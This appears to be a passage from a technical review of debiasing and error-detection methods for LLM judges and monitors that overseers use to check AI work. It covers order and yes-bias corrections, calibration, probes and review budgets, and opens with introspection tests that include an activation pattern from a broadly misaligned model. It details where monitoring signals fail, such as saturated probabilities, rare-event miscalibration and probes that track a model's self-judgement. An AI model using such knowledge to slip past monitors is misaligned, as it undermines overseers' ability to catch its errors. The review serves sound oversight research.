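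An earlier version of their paper took the gap between reports about Qwen and reports about the other model as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own state. They withdrew that interpretation after noticing that the prompt about the other model was much longer. When they asked about Qwen in a similarly long prompt, reports of injection became just as rare at the early layers. A shorter prompt about the other model produced many more reports, though often still fewer than the question about Qwen.

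*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) asked models to start their answers with 1 for no injection or 2 for an injection, instead of "no" or "yes". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues report that the paper found models could not reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a matched change to the input text. A model may therefore detect something unusual without identifying it as a change to its activations.

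Pearson-Vogel and colleagues only briefly tried the injection most relevant to an overseer, a pattern taken from the difference between Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and a version that training had made broadly misaligned. Injecting it raised "yes" by an average of 2.0 points on the questions about injection and 16.6 points on the debatable ones, so they did not count the result as detection.

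## How can order bias and yes-bias be removed?

Order bias and yes-bias both add something to a judge's log-odds that has nothing to do with the quality of the work. If an overseer can estimate the addition, the correction is a subtraction:

corrected log-odds = measured log-odds − estimated bias

The hard part is estimating the bias. An overseer can measure it on every case, which takes a second run of the judge each time, or measure it once and reuse the number, which takes fewer runs but is inaccurate if the bias varies from case to case.

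Reusing one number also limits the correction, because subtracting a constant from every score changes only which cases pass a fixed cutoff and doesn't change the AUROC of a yes-or-no judge.

### Swap and average

Suppose a judge gives a response a probability of 0.90 when it comes first and 0.30 when it comes second. The written verdicts flip, because the judge picks this response in one order and its rival in the other, and overseers commonly record a flip as a tie. With token probabilities, the overseer can average the log-odds from the two orders:

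(2.20 − 0.85) / 2 = 0.675

This corresponds to a probability of 0.66. The position term of about 1.52 cancels, leaving a moderate preference for this response that the tie would have hidden.

Running each pair in both orders takes one extra run per pair and needs no labels. It requires only that position have an equally strong effect in both orders of the same pair, so the bias may differ between pairs. The number of runs rises quickly with more options, since four options have 24 possible orders. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reduced this to four by rotating the options so that each appears once under each letter.

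Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, averaged the probabilities instead of the log-odds when models compared political texts. In the example above, this gives 0.60 instead of 0.66. The difference can be much larger when one probability is close to 0 or 1. If the judge gives a response 0.9999 in first place and 0.20 in second, averaging the log-odds gives 0.98, while averaging the probabilities gives 0.60. The 0.98 is reasonable only if the judge's extreme probabilities are meaningful. The choice between the two averages may matter more for larger models. When Licht and colleagues had two Llama models rate survey answers about immigration, the 70-billion-parameter model was much more confident in its top score than the 8-billion-parameter one.

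An overseer without probabilities can keep only the winners that the judge picks in both orders, but there may be few of them. Zarei and colleagues checked 800 sets of three summaries for each judge and prompt layout. In the worst settings, the judge named a consistent winner for all three pairs in only 117 to 161 of those sets. These consistent preferences rarely contradicted one another. In every setting, at most 1.7% of the sets with three consistent winners contained a cycle, in which the judge preferred the first summary to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first.

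### What a tie costs

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, April 2026) is the largest comparison of corrections for written verdicts. It tested nine strategies on five judges released in 2024 and 2025. One strategy repeated each comparison with the responses swapped and recorded a tie if the two verdicts disagreed. Another combined the swap with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria. The table shows how often the verdicts matched the answer key on 400 pairs from MT-Bench and about 200 from LLMBar.

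| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, swap | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, swap | LLMBar, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 76.0% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 62.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 60.0% | 53.5% |
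| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 78.5% | 81.0% |

Soumik reports that swapping causes a loss of 4 to 13 points on LLMBar, but the detailed results show a loss of 1.5 to 11.1 points for swapping alone. The 13-point figure is Llama's loss under the combined strategy.

Much of this loss comes from the scoring. One response in every LLMBar pair is clearly better, so a tie always counts as wrong. When a judge's verdict flips with the order of the responses, it is right in one of the two orders, so a test with a single order would mark it correct about half the time. Scoring those pairs as wrong therefore lowers accuracy by about half the flip rate, even if the swap loses no information. By this estimate, GPT-4o's 11-point loss means that its verdict flipped on about 22% of the pairs.

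Soumik chose the strict scoring because software that acts on a verdict usually needs a definite answer. That is a fair reason, and it also supports averaging log-odds where they are available, since the average nearly always favours one response. None of the nine strategies averaged log-odds, so the comparison does not show how accurate the extra verdicts from averaging would be.

On MT-Bench, recording ties does less harm and sometimes helps, because the human raters called 24% of the pairs ties. Gemini 2.5 Flash called 4% of them ties in one order and 13% after swapping. The combined strategy's gains for this model and for Claude Sonnet 4 remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. On LLMBar, reasoning in a single order was the safer choice. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's score from 74.0% to 87.0%, improved three other judges by 3 to 4 points and left Gemini 2.5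 Pro unchanged.

### Reading the lean from an empty input

A yes-or-no question has no second order to average over, but an overseer can measure yes-bias by asking the question with nothing to judge. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) introduced this method, called contextual calibration, in *Calibrate Before Use*. They replaced the text to be judged with an empty input such as "N/A" and read the probabilities of the permitted answers. With one prompt for classifying film reviews, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8% even though there was no review.

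The correction divides each answer's probability by its probability on the empty input. If p is P(yes) on the case and e is P(yes) on the empty input, then:

corrected P(yes) = (p/e) / [p/e + (1 − p)/(1 − e)]

Suppose a judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 on the case and 0.80 on the empty input. Dividing each answer's probability on the case by its probability on the empty input gives 0.875 for "yes" and 1.5 for "no". Rescaling these ratios to sum to 1 gives a corrected P(yes) of 0.37. In log-odds, the same correction is 0.85 − 1.39 = −0.54. The verdict changes to "no" because the judge gave "yes" a lower probability on the case than it did with no evidence.

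The method needs only one extra run per prompt, however many cases the judge assesses, and it raised GPT-3's accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. But the result depends on which empty input is used. The table shows GPT-3's accuracy at classifying film reviews and news articles with several of the inputs that Zhao and colleagues tried.

| Empty input | Film reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|
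| No correction | 66.5% | 48.5% |
| "the" | 69.1% | 59.0% |
| "N/A" | 74.2% | 64.5% |
| "abc" | 77.5% | 57.3% |
| Average of "N/A", a mask symbol and an empty string | 79.0% | 66.5% |
| "the man." | 79.4% | 62.0% |

Every input helped, but "abc" was among the better choices for reviews and the worst for news. Averaging several inputs is a reasonable precaution.

More seriously, an input without content can still have a correct answer. If the prompt asks whether "N/A" is a correct solution to an arithmetic problem, a good judge should answer "no". Subtracting that answer as if it were bias would push the judge's verdicts on real solutions towards "yes".

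Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, found a similar failure in tasks with two texts. One task, QNLI, asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. When both texts are "N/A", the model leans towards saying that one follows from the other because they match. Contextual calibration cut the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S on this task from 81.2% to 56.9%.

For position bias, the natural empty input is a pair of identical responses, but this can miss bias that depends on content. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), the judges with the largest order effects declared a tie every time they compared two identical plain responses, yet order affected their verdicts when one response displayed citations. Similarly, the five judges in Soumik's study showed almost no position preference between identical responses, but swapping real responses raised GPT-4o's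 share of ties from 4% to 21%. A correction based on identical pairs would have been close to zero in both studies.

### Estimating the lean from real cases

Zhou and colleagues avoid the empty input by using the cases themselves. Their method, batch calibration, takes the average over M unlabelled cases as the bias. For a yes-or-no judge, with Lᵢ as the log-odds on case i:

corrected log-odds = Lᵢ − (1/M) Σⱼ Lⱼ

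If the average log-odds are 1.0, subtracting them moves a case with a P(yes) of 0.70 from log-odds of 0.85 to −0.15, or a probability of 0.46. The method needs no extra runs, and about ten cases were enough for good results. Across 13 classification tasks, it raised PaLM 2-S's average accuracy from 66.2% to 74.4%, while contextual calibration lowered it to 62.4%. But the larger PaLM 2-L lost about 3 points on each of two paraphrase-detection tests.

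Batch calibration assumes that an unbiased judge would be undecided on average. This is roughly true on a balanced test set but badly wrong when an overseer is looking for rare events. Suppose a monitor asks whether each of 10,000 agent actions is harmful, and 20 of them are. If the log-odds on harmless actions are around −4, the average over all actions is also about −4. Batch calibration subtracts this average as bias, even though "no" is the correct answer for nearly all the actions. A harmless action at −3.5 then moves to 0.5 and is flagged as harmful under the default cutoff of 0, as are thousands of other harmless actions.

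With some labelled cases, an overseer can limit the damage by subtracting only a fraction γ of the average, where 0 means no correction and 1 means full correction. Zhou and colleagues chose the γ that gave the highest accuracy on the labelled cases, which raised average accuracy by another percentage point.

Judges that give ratings need a separate correction for each number on the scale. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* estimates these by asking the judge for random numbers. If r(k) is the average probability of score k in reply to those requests, and the scale has K scores, the method adds this amount to the logit for k:

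λ [ln(1/K) − ln r(k)]

The correction lowers the probability of numbers that the judge produces too often and raises it for those the judge neglects. Its strength, λ, is set using labelled examples. Unlike a constant shift between "yes" and "no", this correction can change the ranking of cases, because it reshapes each distribution and so changes the expected scores by different amounts.

The researchers compared asking for random numbers after the task's instructions with contextual calibration on five open-weight judges and four tasks, using rank correlation with human scores. Contextual calibration raised the average correlation on all four tasks, but lowered it in 6 of the 20 combinations of judge and task. Asking for random numbers did better on average than contextual calibration in two tasks and worse in the other two. Neither method is safe to apply without testing it on the judge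 in use.

### PriDe

For order bias, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues developed a cheaper version of swapping called PriDe, short for "debiasing with prior estimation". It assumes that the probability of an answer letter is proportional to two factors:

P(letter) ∝ prior preference for the letter × preference for the option behind it

PriDe rotates the options on a small sample of cases and averages the log-probability of each letter. Every option appears once behind every letter, so preferences for the options add the same amount to each average, and the differences between the averages reflect only the prior. With two responses, this difference is the position term b from the additive model, which includes any preference for the letter attached to that position. In the swapping example, b is 1.52, which corresponds to a prior of 0.82 for first place.

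The overseer then averages the priors from the sample and applies the result to the remaining cases, which need only one run each. Suppose the average prior for the first position is 0.75, and in a new pair the judge gives the first response a probability of 0.70. Dividing each response's probability by the prior for its position, as in contextual calibration, and rescaling the two to sum to 1 gives the first response 0.44, so the second response wins. For 1,000 pairs and a sample of 5%, PriDe takes 1,050 runs, compared with 2,000 for swapping every pair.

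Zheng, Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 20 models and three multiple-choice benchmarks. It mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence. Priors estimated on one subject reduced the bias in others, with a slight loss of accuracy when the subjects were very different, so they advise estimating the prior again when the material changes. They also tried telling GPT-3.5 that the options were in random order and that it should consider them fairly. On MMLU, this slightly increased the imbalance between option letters.

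PriDe applies the same average correction to every pair, so it fails when the bias differs from pair to pair, as it did for responses with and without citations. The correction could be too large for one kind of pair and too small for the other.

### Asking the opposite question

The pair of opposite questions that measures yes-bias can also remove it case by case. Suppose a judge gives a P(yes) of 0.80 when asked whether the solution is correct and, in a new conversation, 0.60 when asked whether it is incorrect. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41. Half the difference is the corrected value:

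(1.39 − 0.41) / 2 = 0.49

Combining the judge's token probabilities for "Is the solution correct?" and "Is the solution incorrect?" cancels its bias towards "yes", which is about 0.90 in log-odds, and gives a probability of 0.62 that the solution is correct. An overseer with only the written verdicts would see "yes" to both questions and learn that the judge contradicts itself, but not which answer it favours once the bias is removed.

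The calculation assumes that the second question reverses the judgement and leaves the lean unchanged. Negation can break both parts of this assumption. Let d be the judgement and y the lean on the first question, and suppose that the log-odds on the second are −κd + y′. Half the difference is then:

(1 + κ)d/2 + (y − y′)/2

This equals d only if κ is 1 and the two leans are equal. If a judge overlooks the "in" in "incorrect", it answers the same question twice, so κ is −1 and the corrected probability is 0.5 whatever the quality of the solution. Claude Sonnet 4.6's very different answers to "incorrect" and "not correct" showed that the second term is also a risk.

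Some questions have no exact opposite. A judge may call a solution with a sound method and a small slip neither "correct" nor "incorrect", so answering "no" to both questions can be reasonable rather than biased.

One way to avoid negation is to show the judge both statements, "the solution is correct" and "the solution is incorrect", labelled A and B, and then swap them. The judge then picks a letter instead of answering "yes" or "no", and averaging over the two orders removes its preference for a letter or position. The overseer still needs to check that this format does not change the judge's other answers.

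### Subtracting the shift on control questions

Sometimes an overseer wants to know whether a change to the prompt or to the model has altered the judge's view on one question, or just made "yes" more likely on every question. The introspection experiments faced this problem, and their control questions suggest a correction:

specific shift = change in log-odds on the target question − average change on the control questions

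Adding a document to the prompt can make a model more likely to answer "yes" even to questions whose answers the document should not affect. Subtracting the average shift on those questions can remove this bias. Suppose the document raises the log-odds of "yes" to "Did the agent break the rules?" by 1.5, and raises them by 1.2 on average for the unaffected questions. Only the remaining 0.3 is specific to the question about the rules. The subtraction has to use log-odds because, near 0% and 100%, even a large shift in log-odds changes the probability by only a few percentage points.

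Each control question needs two runs, one before and one after the change, but the overseer can reuse the results across many cases if the change is always the same. The correction assumes that the general shift is equally strong on the target and the controls, so the controls should resemble the target in length, plausibility and the judge's initial uncertainty. The change must also be irrelevant to the controls, because subtracting a real effect on them removes part of the effect the overseer wants to measure.

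Control questions can also be used to estimate a model's consistent bias toward "yes" or "no". If half of them should get a "yes" and half a "no", and the two halves are equally difficult, an unbiased model's log-odds should average zero, so any difference from zero estimates the bias. This avoids batch calibration's problem with rare events, because the overseer chooses the balance. However, it requires questions with known answers, and the bias on those questions may not match the bias on real cases.

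### Fitting a correction to labels

With labelled cases, an overseer can fit the correction directly. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues popularised in 2017, divides the log-odds L by a number T. Platt scaling, from 1999, fits both a slope a and an offset c:

temperature scaling: corrected log-odds = L / T

Platt scaling: corrected log-odds = aL + c

In Platt scaling, the overseer chooses the slope and offset that give the labels the highest probability. This requires no extra runs of the judge once it has assessed the labelled cases. For a yes-or-no judge, contextual calibration is Platt scaling with a slope of 1 and an offset calculated from the judge's output on an empty input instead of from labels.

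Temperature scaling cannot remove yes-bias, because it moves every probability towards or away from 0.5 but never across it. Suppose a judge leans towards "yes" by 1.0 in log-odds, so it gives "yes" a probability of 0.73 when the evidence is evenly balanced. A temperature of 2.5 reduces this to 0.60, which still favours "yes". Platt scaling with a slope of 0.4 and an offset of −0.4 reduces it to 0.50.

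Neither method changes the ranking if the slope is positive. If one case has higher log-odds than another, it still will after the overseer multiplies both by the same positive number and adds the same offset to each. AUROC and recall at a fixed false-positive rate therefore stay the same. A negative fitted slope would reverse the ranking, and suggests that the judge's scores ranked the labelled cases worse than guessing would.

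For the same reason, neither method restores a saturated signal. A temperature of 10 turns verdict probabilities of 0.99998 and 0.99999 into 0.75 and 0.76, which look more informative but are in the same order as before. If that order did not separate right verdicts from wrong ones, the new numbers don't either. If the interface rounds both probabilities to 1.000, no function of that number can distinguish them. If 85 of 100 such verdicts are correct, Platt scaling can map them all to about 0.85, which is well calibrated but doesn't help the overseer find the 15 mistakes.

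### Corrections without token probabilities

Subtracting a bias requires a numeric score, which a single written "yes" does not provide. Repeated verdicts can provide one but take much more compute. GPT-3.5 did not return probabilities, so Zheng, Zhou and colleagues sampled 100 answers to estimate each distribution for PriDe. The table shows what each method needs and what can still be done with one written verdict per prompt.

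| Method | Extra runs of the judge | With written verdicts only |
|---|---|---|
| Swap and average | One per pair | Detects flips and records ties |
| Contextual calibration | One per empty input | Needs repeated verdicts |
| Batch calibration | None | Needs repeated verdicts |
| PriDe | One per sampled pair | Needs repeated verdicts |
| Opposed questions | One per case | Detects contradictions |
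| Control questions | Two per control | Compares rates of "yes" over many cases |
| Temperature and Platt scaling | None, but labels are necessary | Works on stated confidence |

An overseer who wants to rank models, and does not need to correct each verdict, can instead use the method of Cai and colleagues. They fit their position model to many written verdicts at once, then use a limited number of human comparisons to align the result with people's preferences. The second step is needed because removing position bias does not make a judge's preferences match people's.

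### Tests on recent open-weight judges

*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares PriDe with newer methods, including *CalibraEval* (2024) and the paper's own training method, PA-GRPO. CalibraEval learns, without labels, to adjust a judge's probabilities so that its verdicts agree across the two orders. The first figure in each cell is consistency, the share of MT-Bench pairs on which the judge chose the same response in both orders, and the second is accuracy.

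| Judge | No correction | PriDe | CalibraEval | PA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.2% / 59.6% | 46.2% / 65.6% | 42.1% / 62.3% | 88.0% / 77.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.3% / 71.2% | 66.7% / 72.6% | 62.1% / 72.4% | 86.4% / 78.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.4% / 78.5% | 86.1% / 77.2% | 79.1% / 78.8% | 91.6% / 81.4% |

PriDe helped most where the bias was largest. For Qwen3-32B, it made the verdicts slightly more consistent but less accurate, while CalibraEval did the reverse. PriDe raised consistency in 11 of the 12 combinations of three judges and four benchmarks, and CalibraEval did so in 8. PriDe's exception was Llama on JudgeBench, where consistency fell from 34.8% to 16.2%. An overseer should therefore check both consistency and accuracy on labelled pairs before adopting either correction.

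PA-GRPO trains the judge itself with reinforcement learning. The judge assesses each training pair in both orders. It earns a point for a correct choice and another if its choices in the two orders match, and loses a point for each failure. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same kind of task, without the reward for matching, brought Qwen3-32B to 90.6% consistency and 81.0% accuracy. Most of that model's improvement therefore came from learning to judge better. The reward for matching mattered more for Llama, whose consistency was 80.6% with ordinary training and 88.0% with PA-GRPO.

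Training requires labelled comparisons and access to the model's weights, and it did not remove the bias completely. On JudgeBench, the trained Llama model made the same choice 79.0% of the time when only the letters changed places, but 45.5% of the time when the responses changed places and kept their letters.

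## Which signal finds the most errors?

To find out which signal catches the most mistakes, researchers have to compare several on the same cases, because correcting one signal for option order or for a lean towards "yes" does not show whether another would have caught more. The results of these comparisons differ, largely because only some judges reasoned before the verdict and only some signals were trained on labelled examples.

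### Judges that write an analysis first

Qi and colleagues work at the job-search company Indeed, where judges check generated text about jobs and candidates against source documents. In their tests, GPT-4.1-mini listed the claims in a text, looked for evidence on each, and returned an analysis and a yes-or-no verdict in JSON.

On three public benchmarks, the token probability of the verdict was above 0.999 in at least 99.4% of cases. The table shows how well two signals separate right verdicts from wrong ones, measured by AUROC.

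| Signal | SummEval (news summaries) | FEVER (claims checked against Wikipedia) | SciFact (scientific claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.371 | 0.523 | 0.511 |
| VERDI | 0.717 | 0.737 | 0.910 |

VERDI, which uses a single reply, also did better than a method that samples five reasoning texts and measures their agreement. On 500 cases from each benchmark, VERDI scored 0.667 on SummEval and 0.737 on FEVER, while the other method scored 0.652 and 0.582.

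Saturation can explain an AUROC near 0.5, but not the 0.371 on SummEval, where wrong verdicts tended to have slightly higher probabilities than right ones. Reversing the ranking would give 0.629. For the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B, the token probability scored 0.325 on the same benchmark, and reversing the ranking would give 0.675, which is better than VERDI's 0.637.

Fitting the token probabilities to labels with a negative slope would have reversed their order, although Qi and colleagues argue that fitting would not help because the probabilities hardly vary. Only VERDI had labels to learn from, and without labels an overseer could not know that the order needed reversing. On Indeed's own checks, higher token probabilities usually went with correct verdicts.

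Those internal checks also allow a comparison with stated confidence. Each check covered about 476 human-labelled cases, and the table gives the AUROC for the four checks that have results for all three signals.

| Check | Token probability | Stated confidence | VERDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the text attribute any claims to the candidate? | 0.912 | 0.851 | 0.806 |
| Are the attributed claims accurate? | 0.716 | 0.632 | 0.825 |
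| Are the listed skills relevant? | 0.840 | 0.610 | 0.877 |
| Does the text promise too much? | 0.602 | 0.735 | 0.459 |

Token probabilities beat stated confidence on three of the four checks. But the judge was right 98.7% of the time on the first check, so that comparison is based on only about six mistakes. The comparison on the fourth check is based on about 19 mistakes, and those on the second and third are based on more than 50 each. Indeed's data are private, so outside researchers can't repeat the test.

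### What VERDI reads from the analysis

VERDI computes three main signals from the judge's written analysis. Step-verdict alignment is the share of steps that agree with the final verdict, counting only steps that reach their own conclusion. Claim-level margin is the share of claims that point in the majority direction. The evidence grounding score is the share of quoted text that appears in the source, weighted by length. A logistic regression fitted on labelled cases combines these signals with counts of words, hedges, negations and quotations.

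Suppose a text says that a candidate has five years of Python experience, led a team of 12 and holds a cloud-computing certificate. The résumé supports every claim except the one about the team, so the judge answers "no". Two of the three claims have the same result, which gives a margin of 0.67. Qi and colleagues also give the alignment as 0.67 in this example, but by their own definition it should be 0.33, because only the step about the team supports "no".

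The example also shows a weakness in the alignment signal. The rule is that one unsupported claim is enough for a "no", so a sound rejection can seem to contradict most of its own analysis.

Qi and colleagues think VERDI works because a mistaken judge often reaches a verdict that its own steps do not support. This explanation fits their check on attributed claims, where the average alignment was 0.93 for right verdicts and 0.69 for wrong ones, but it fits the public data less well. On FEVER, alignment alone had an AUROC of 0.529, while counting words such as "not" and "never" scored 0.718, almost as high as the full method. The count may mostly indicate which verdict the judge gave, which would help if one verdict was wrong more often than the other. Also, 59% of the judge's errors on FEVER had an alignment of at least 0.8, so in those cases the analysis was consistent but wrong.

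VERDI is most useful when other signals are unavailable. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, returns no logprobs when it reasons. When this model judged the accuracy of attributed claims, VERDI flagged 17.6% of its verdicts, and these included 71.1% of its errors. This result uses the cutoff that best separated correct verdicts from incorrect ones.

### Probes on reasoning judges

An overseer with access to a judge's activations can train a probe on them instead. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) did this for judges that reason before choosing between two responses. Their probe is a linear formula that uses activations from one middle layer at the last token to predict whether the verdict is right. They trained it on 4,000 labelled verdicts covering knowledge, mathematics, coding and human preferences, then tested it on JudgeBench, which was not in the training data.

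Across seven judges, the AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.64 for a score based on the probability of the most likely token, from 0.47 to 0.69 for stated confidence, and from 0.52 to 0.71 for the probe. Stated confidence beat the token score for every judge, though the difference was negligible for one. The probe beat stated confidence for six judges, by at most 0.06 and, for two of them, by only 0.002.

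This is not a clean test of verdict probabilities. The Qwen judges, for instance, scored each response from 0 to 10 with one decimal place, so no single token contained the whole verdict. Still, the result fits *Reasoning's Razor* by Chegini and colleagues, which found that token probabilities become much less useful once a judge has reasoned.

The probe's advantage was much larger in calibration, but only on the harder benchmark. J1-Llama-8B, a model trained to judge, was right on 54.9% of pairs in JudgeBench and 84.4% in the easier RewardBench. The calibration error of its stated confidence was 0.26 on JudgeBench and 0.007 on RewardBench, compared with 0.14 and 0.19 for the probe. A judge that always stated a confidence a little over 80% would have roughly the same errors as J1-Llama-8B. The model's near-perfect calibration on RewardBench may therefore mean only that its usual stated confidence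 happened to match its accuracy there, which would not help an overseer find the mistakes.

### Two readouts of a direct verdict

Gulati and Wunder compared a probe with P(yes) when the judge answers "yes" or "no" without reasoning first. Both signals came from the same run of the model on the same prompt, so any difference between them comes from how each was read from the model.

Their probe reads attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens. They selected the 32 heads that best separated right solutions from wrong ones in the training data and trained a small neural network on those heads' outputs. Both steps required thousands of labelled solutions from the same model and benchmark, whereas P(yes) required none.

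The table shows how many of the wrong solutions an overseer would catch by reviewing the 5% of all solutions with the lowest scores. The last column shows the most that such a review could catch, which is 5% divided by the share of solutions that are wrong.

| Model and benchmark | Wrong solutions | AUROC, P(yes) | AUROC, probe | Errors caught, P(yes) | Errors caught, probe | Most possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
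| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6.1% | 0.848 | 0.879 | 26.3% | 48.7% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 8.1% | 0.873 | 0.858 | 30.8% | 40.2% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.8% | 0.697 | 0.813 | 12.0% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 18.4% | 0.822 | 0.914 | 20.0% | 25.4% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 27.0% | 0.848 | 0.888 | 15.7% | 17.0% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49.4% | 0.696 | 0.865 | 8.0% | 10.1% | 10% |

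The probe caught more errors than P(yes) in all six settings, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points. These gains are hard to compare because the ceilings differ so much. For Llama on MATH, a gain of 2.1 points took the probe to the ceiling. Nearly every solution it flagged was wrong, versus about 79% of those P(yes) flagged.

### AUROC as an average over review budgets

For Qwen on GSM8K, P(yes) had the slightly higher AUROC, yet the probe caught more errors at 5% review. Gulati and Wunder prove an identity that explains how this can happen. Let m be the share of cases the overseer reviews, starting with the most suspicious, R(m) the share of all errors caught by then, and π the share of cases that are errors. Then:

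∫₀¹ R(m) dm = π/2 + (1 − π) · AUROC

The left side is the share of errors caught, averaged over every budget from reviewing nothing to reviewing everything. To see why the identity holds, imagine the budget growing steadily. At each point, let T be the share of errors reviewed so far and F the share of correct cases reviewed so far. The budget used is then:

m = πT + (1 − π)F

Since R(m) is T, its average over m is a weighted sum of two averages. The first, with weight π, is the average of T as T rises from 0 to 1, which is always 1/2. The second, with weight 1 − π, is the average of T as F rises from 0 to 1, which is the area under the curve of T against F, or the AUROC.

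With a finite number of cases N, the right side gains an extra term, 1/(2N). In the earlier example of five solutions, two of them wrong, the AUROC was 5/6. Reviewing one, two, three, four or five solutions in order of suspicion catches 50%, 50%, 100%, 100% and 100% of the errors, an average of 80%. The formula gives the same result: 0.2 + 0.6 × 5/6 + 0.1 = 0.8.

For Qwen on GSM8K, the identity implies that P(yes) catches 84% of errors on average across all budgets, and the probe 83%. But this average weights budgets between 75% and 80% as heavily as those between 0% and 5%. With a 5% budget, the overseer reads 66 of the 1,319 solutions and would find about 43 of the 107 errors using the probe, or about 33 using P(yes).

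Which signal is better can therefore depend on the review budget. With a 20% budget, Gulati and Wunder could no longer distinguish the two signals for Qwen or Gemma on GSM8K, although the probe stayed ahead on MATH. An overseer who knows the review budget should compare signals at that budget, on labelled cases with a realistic share of errors.

Finding more errors also doesn't guarantee fixing more of them. In a further test on GSM8K, Gulati and Wunder sent the 10% of problems with the lowest scores back to the model for five new attempts and a majority vote. Llama's accuracy was 1.2 points higher when they selected the problems with the probe rather than with P(yes). Gemma's accuracy was the same with either signal. Retrying every problem this way would have corrected only 19 of Gemma's answers and made 7 correct ones wrong, so better error detection could have improved its accuracy only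 slightly.

### Why probes struggle on new material

The probe's advantage disappeared when Gulati and Wunder trained it on one benchmark and tested it on the other. P(yes) then had the higher AUROC in five of the six tests. With Llama on MATH, for example, the transferred probe scored 0.595 and P(yes) 0.696. The exception was Llama on GSM8K, where the probe scored 0.757 and P(yes) 0.697.

The models' numerical precision and maximum reply length also differed between the two benchmarks, so the change of problems may not explain the whole loss. In the same test with Llama on MATH, a classifier also trained on GSM8K scored 0.771 using seven simple features of the solution, such as the number of words and digits, so access to the model's activations was no advantage there.

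Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, offers a likely explanation for the poor transfer. Models usually accept their correct answers and reject their wrong ones, so a probe trained on correctness may instead learn the model's judgement of its answer. Lu separated the two by looking at correct answers the model confidently rejected and wrong answers it confidently accepted.

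Four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters answered mathematics problems and questions about film actors. For each subject, Lu subtracted the average activations for wrong answers from those for correct ones, then used the difference to score the conflicting cases in the other subject. Wrong but endorsed answers scored higher than correct but rejected ones in 57% to 87% of comparisons, depending on the model and the direction of transfer. A measure of correctness should score the correct answers higher.

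Lu then estimated one pattern associated with correctness and another associated with the model's own judgement. The judgement pattern worked in the other subject in all eight tests. The correctness pattern ranked the conflicting cases the wrong way round in all eight, though one result was compatible with chance.

If this holds for other probes, the part of a probe's signal that carries over to new material is largely what P(yes) already provides without training. That would explain why P(yes) usually beat the transferred probes. It would also mean that a probe and P(yes) can make the same confident mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent checks.

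However, Lu's patterns are simple averages, and the test covers only confident conflicts. Gulati and Wunder used a more flexible probe but acknowledge that they cannot tell whether it tracks correctness or the judge's belief. The probe caught more errors than P(yes) on familiar material, so it must capture some information that P(yes) does not.

### Ratings of articles and responses

When a judge gives ratings, there is often no single error to find, so researchers measure how well the scores rank cases. The largest such comparison, *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (Thelwall and Yang, 2025), used 96,800 articles that British universities had submitted to a national assessment of research quality. GPT-4o-mini rated each article from one to four stars five times, based on its title and abstract.

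The assessment's organisers had destroyed the scores of individual articles, so Thelwall and Yang used the average score of the department that submitted each article. This is a rough proxy, because a strong department also submits weaker articles. It can still show which method agrees best with the experts, as long as its errors do not favour one method.

One prompt asked for the percentage chance of each star rating, and the researchers averaged the ratings, weighted by those percentages. These averages agreed with the proxy substantially less than scores from an ordinary prompt that let the model discuss the article first. The percentages had little to do with the article. More than half of the replies gave exactly 10%, 20%, 40% and 30% for one to four stars, which averages to 2.9. In the model's other replies to this prompt about the same articles, three stars had the highest percentage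 more than 90% of the time.

Another prompt asked only for the star rating, and Thelwall and Yang computed the expected score from the token probabilities. Overall, these expected scores agreed slightly better with the proxy than the ordinary prompt's scores did. This method was the best in 24 of 34 fields, which contained 98% of the articles, but in only three of the ten arts and humanities fields. The short prompt's most likely scores did worse than the ordinary prompt, so the short prompt did not cause the improvement.

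Here, probabilities near 1 were still useful. In one reply, three stars had a probability of 0.997 and two stars 0.003, for an expected score of 2.997. That is low enough to rank the article below another with no probability on two stars. Saturated probabilities can therefore still rank articles, but an overseer has to test whether such small differences mean anything.

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) tested more signals on judges that saw one response at a time. The judges either wrote a score from 1 to 10 or said whether the response was good. The researchers also trained linear probes on labelled pairs of better and worse responses. The table shows how often each signal gave the better response the higher score, averaged over ten benchmarks.

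| Judge | Written score | Expected score | P(yes) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | not tested |
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Prometheus-v2 7B | 66% | 0% | 7% | 73% |

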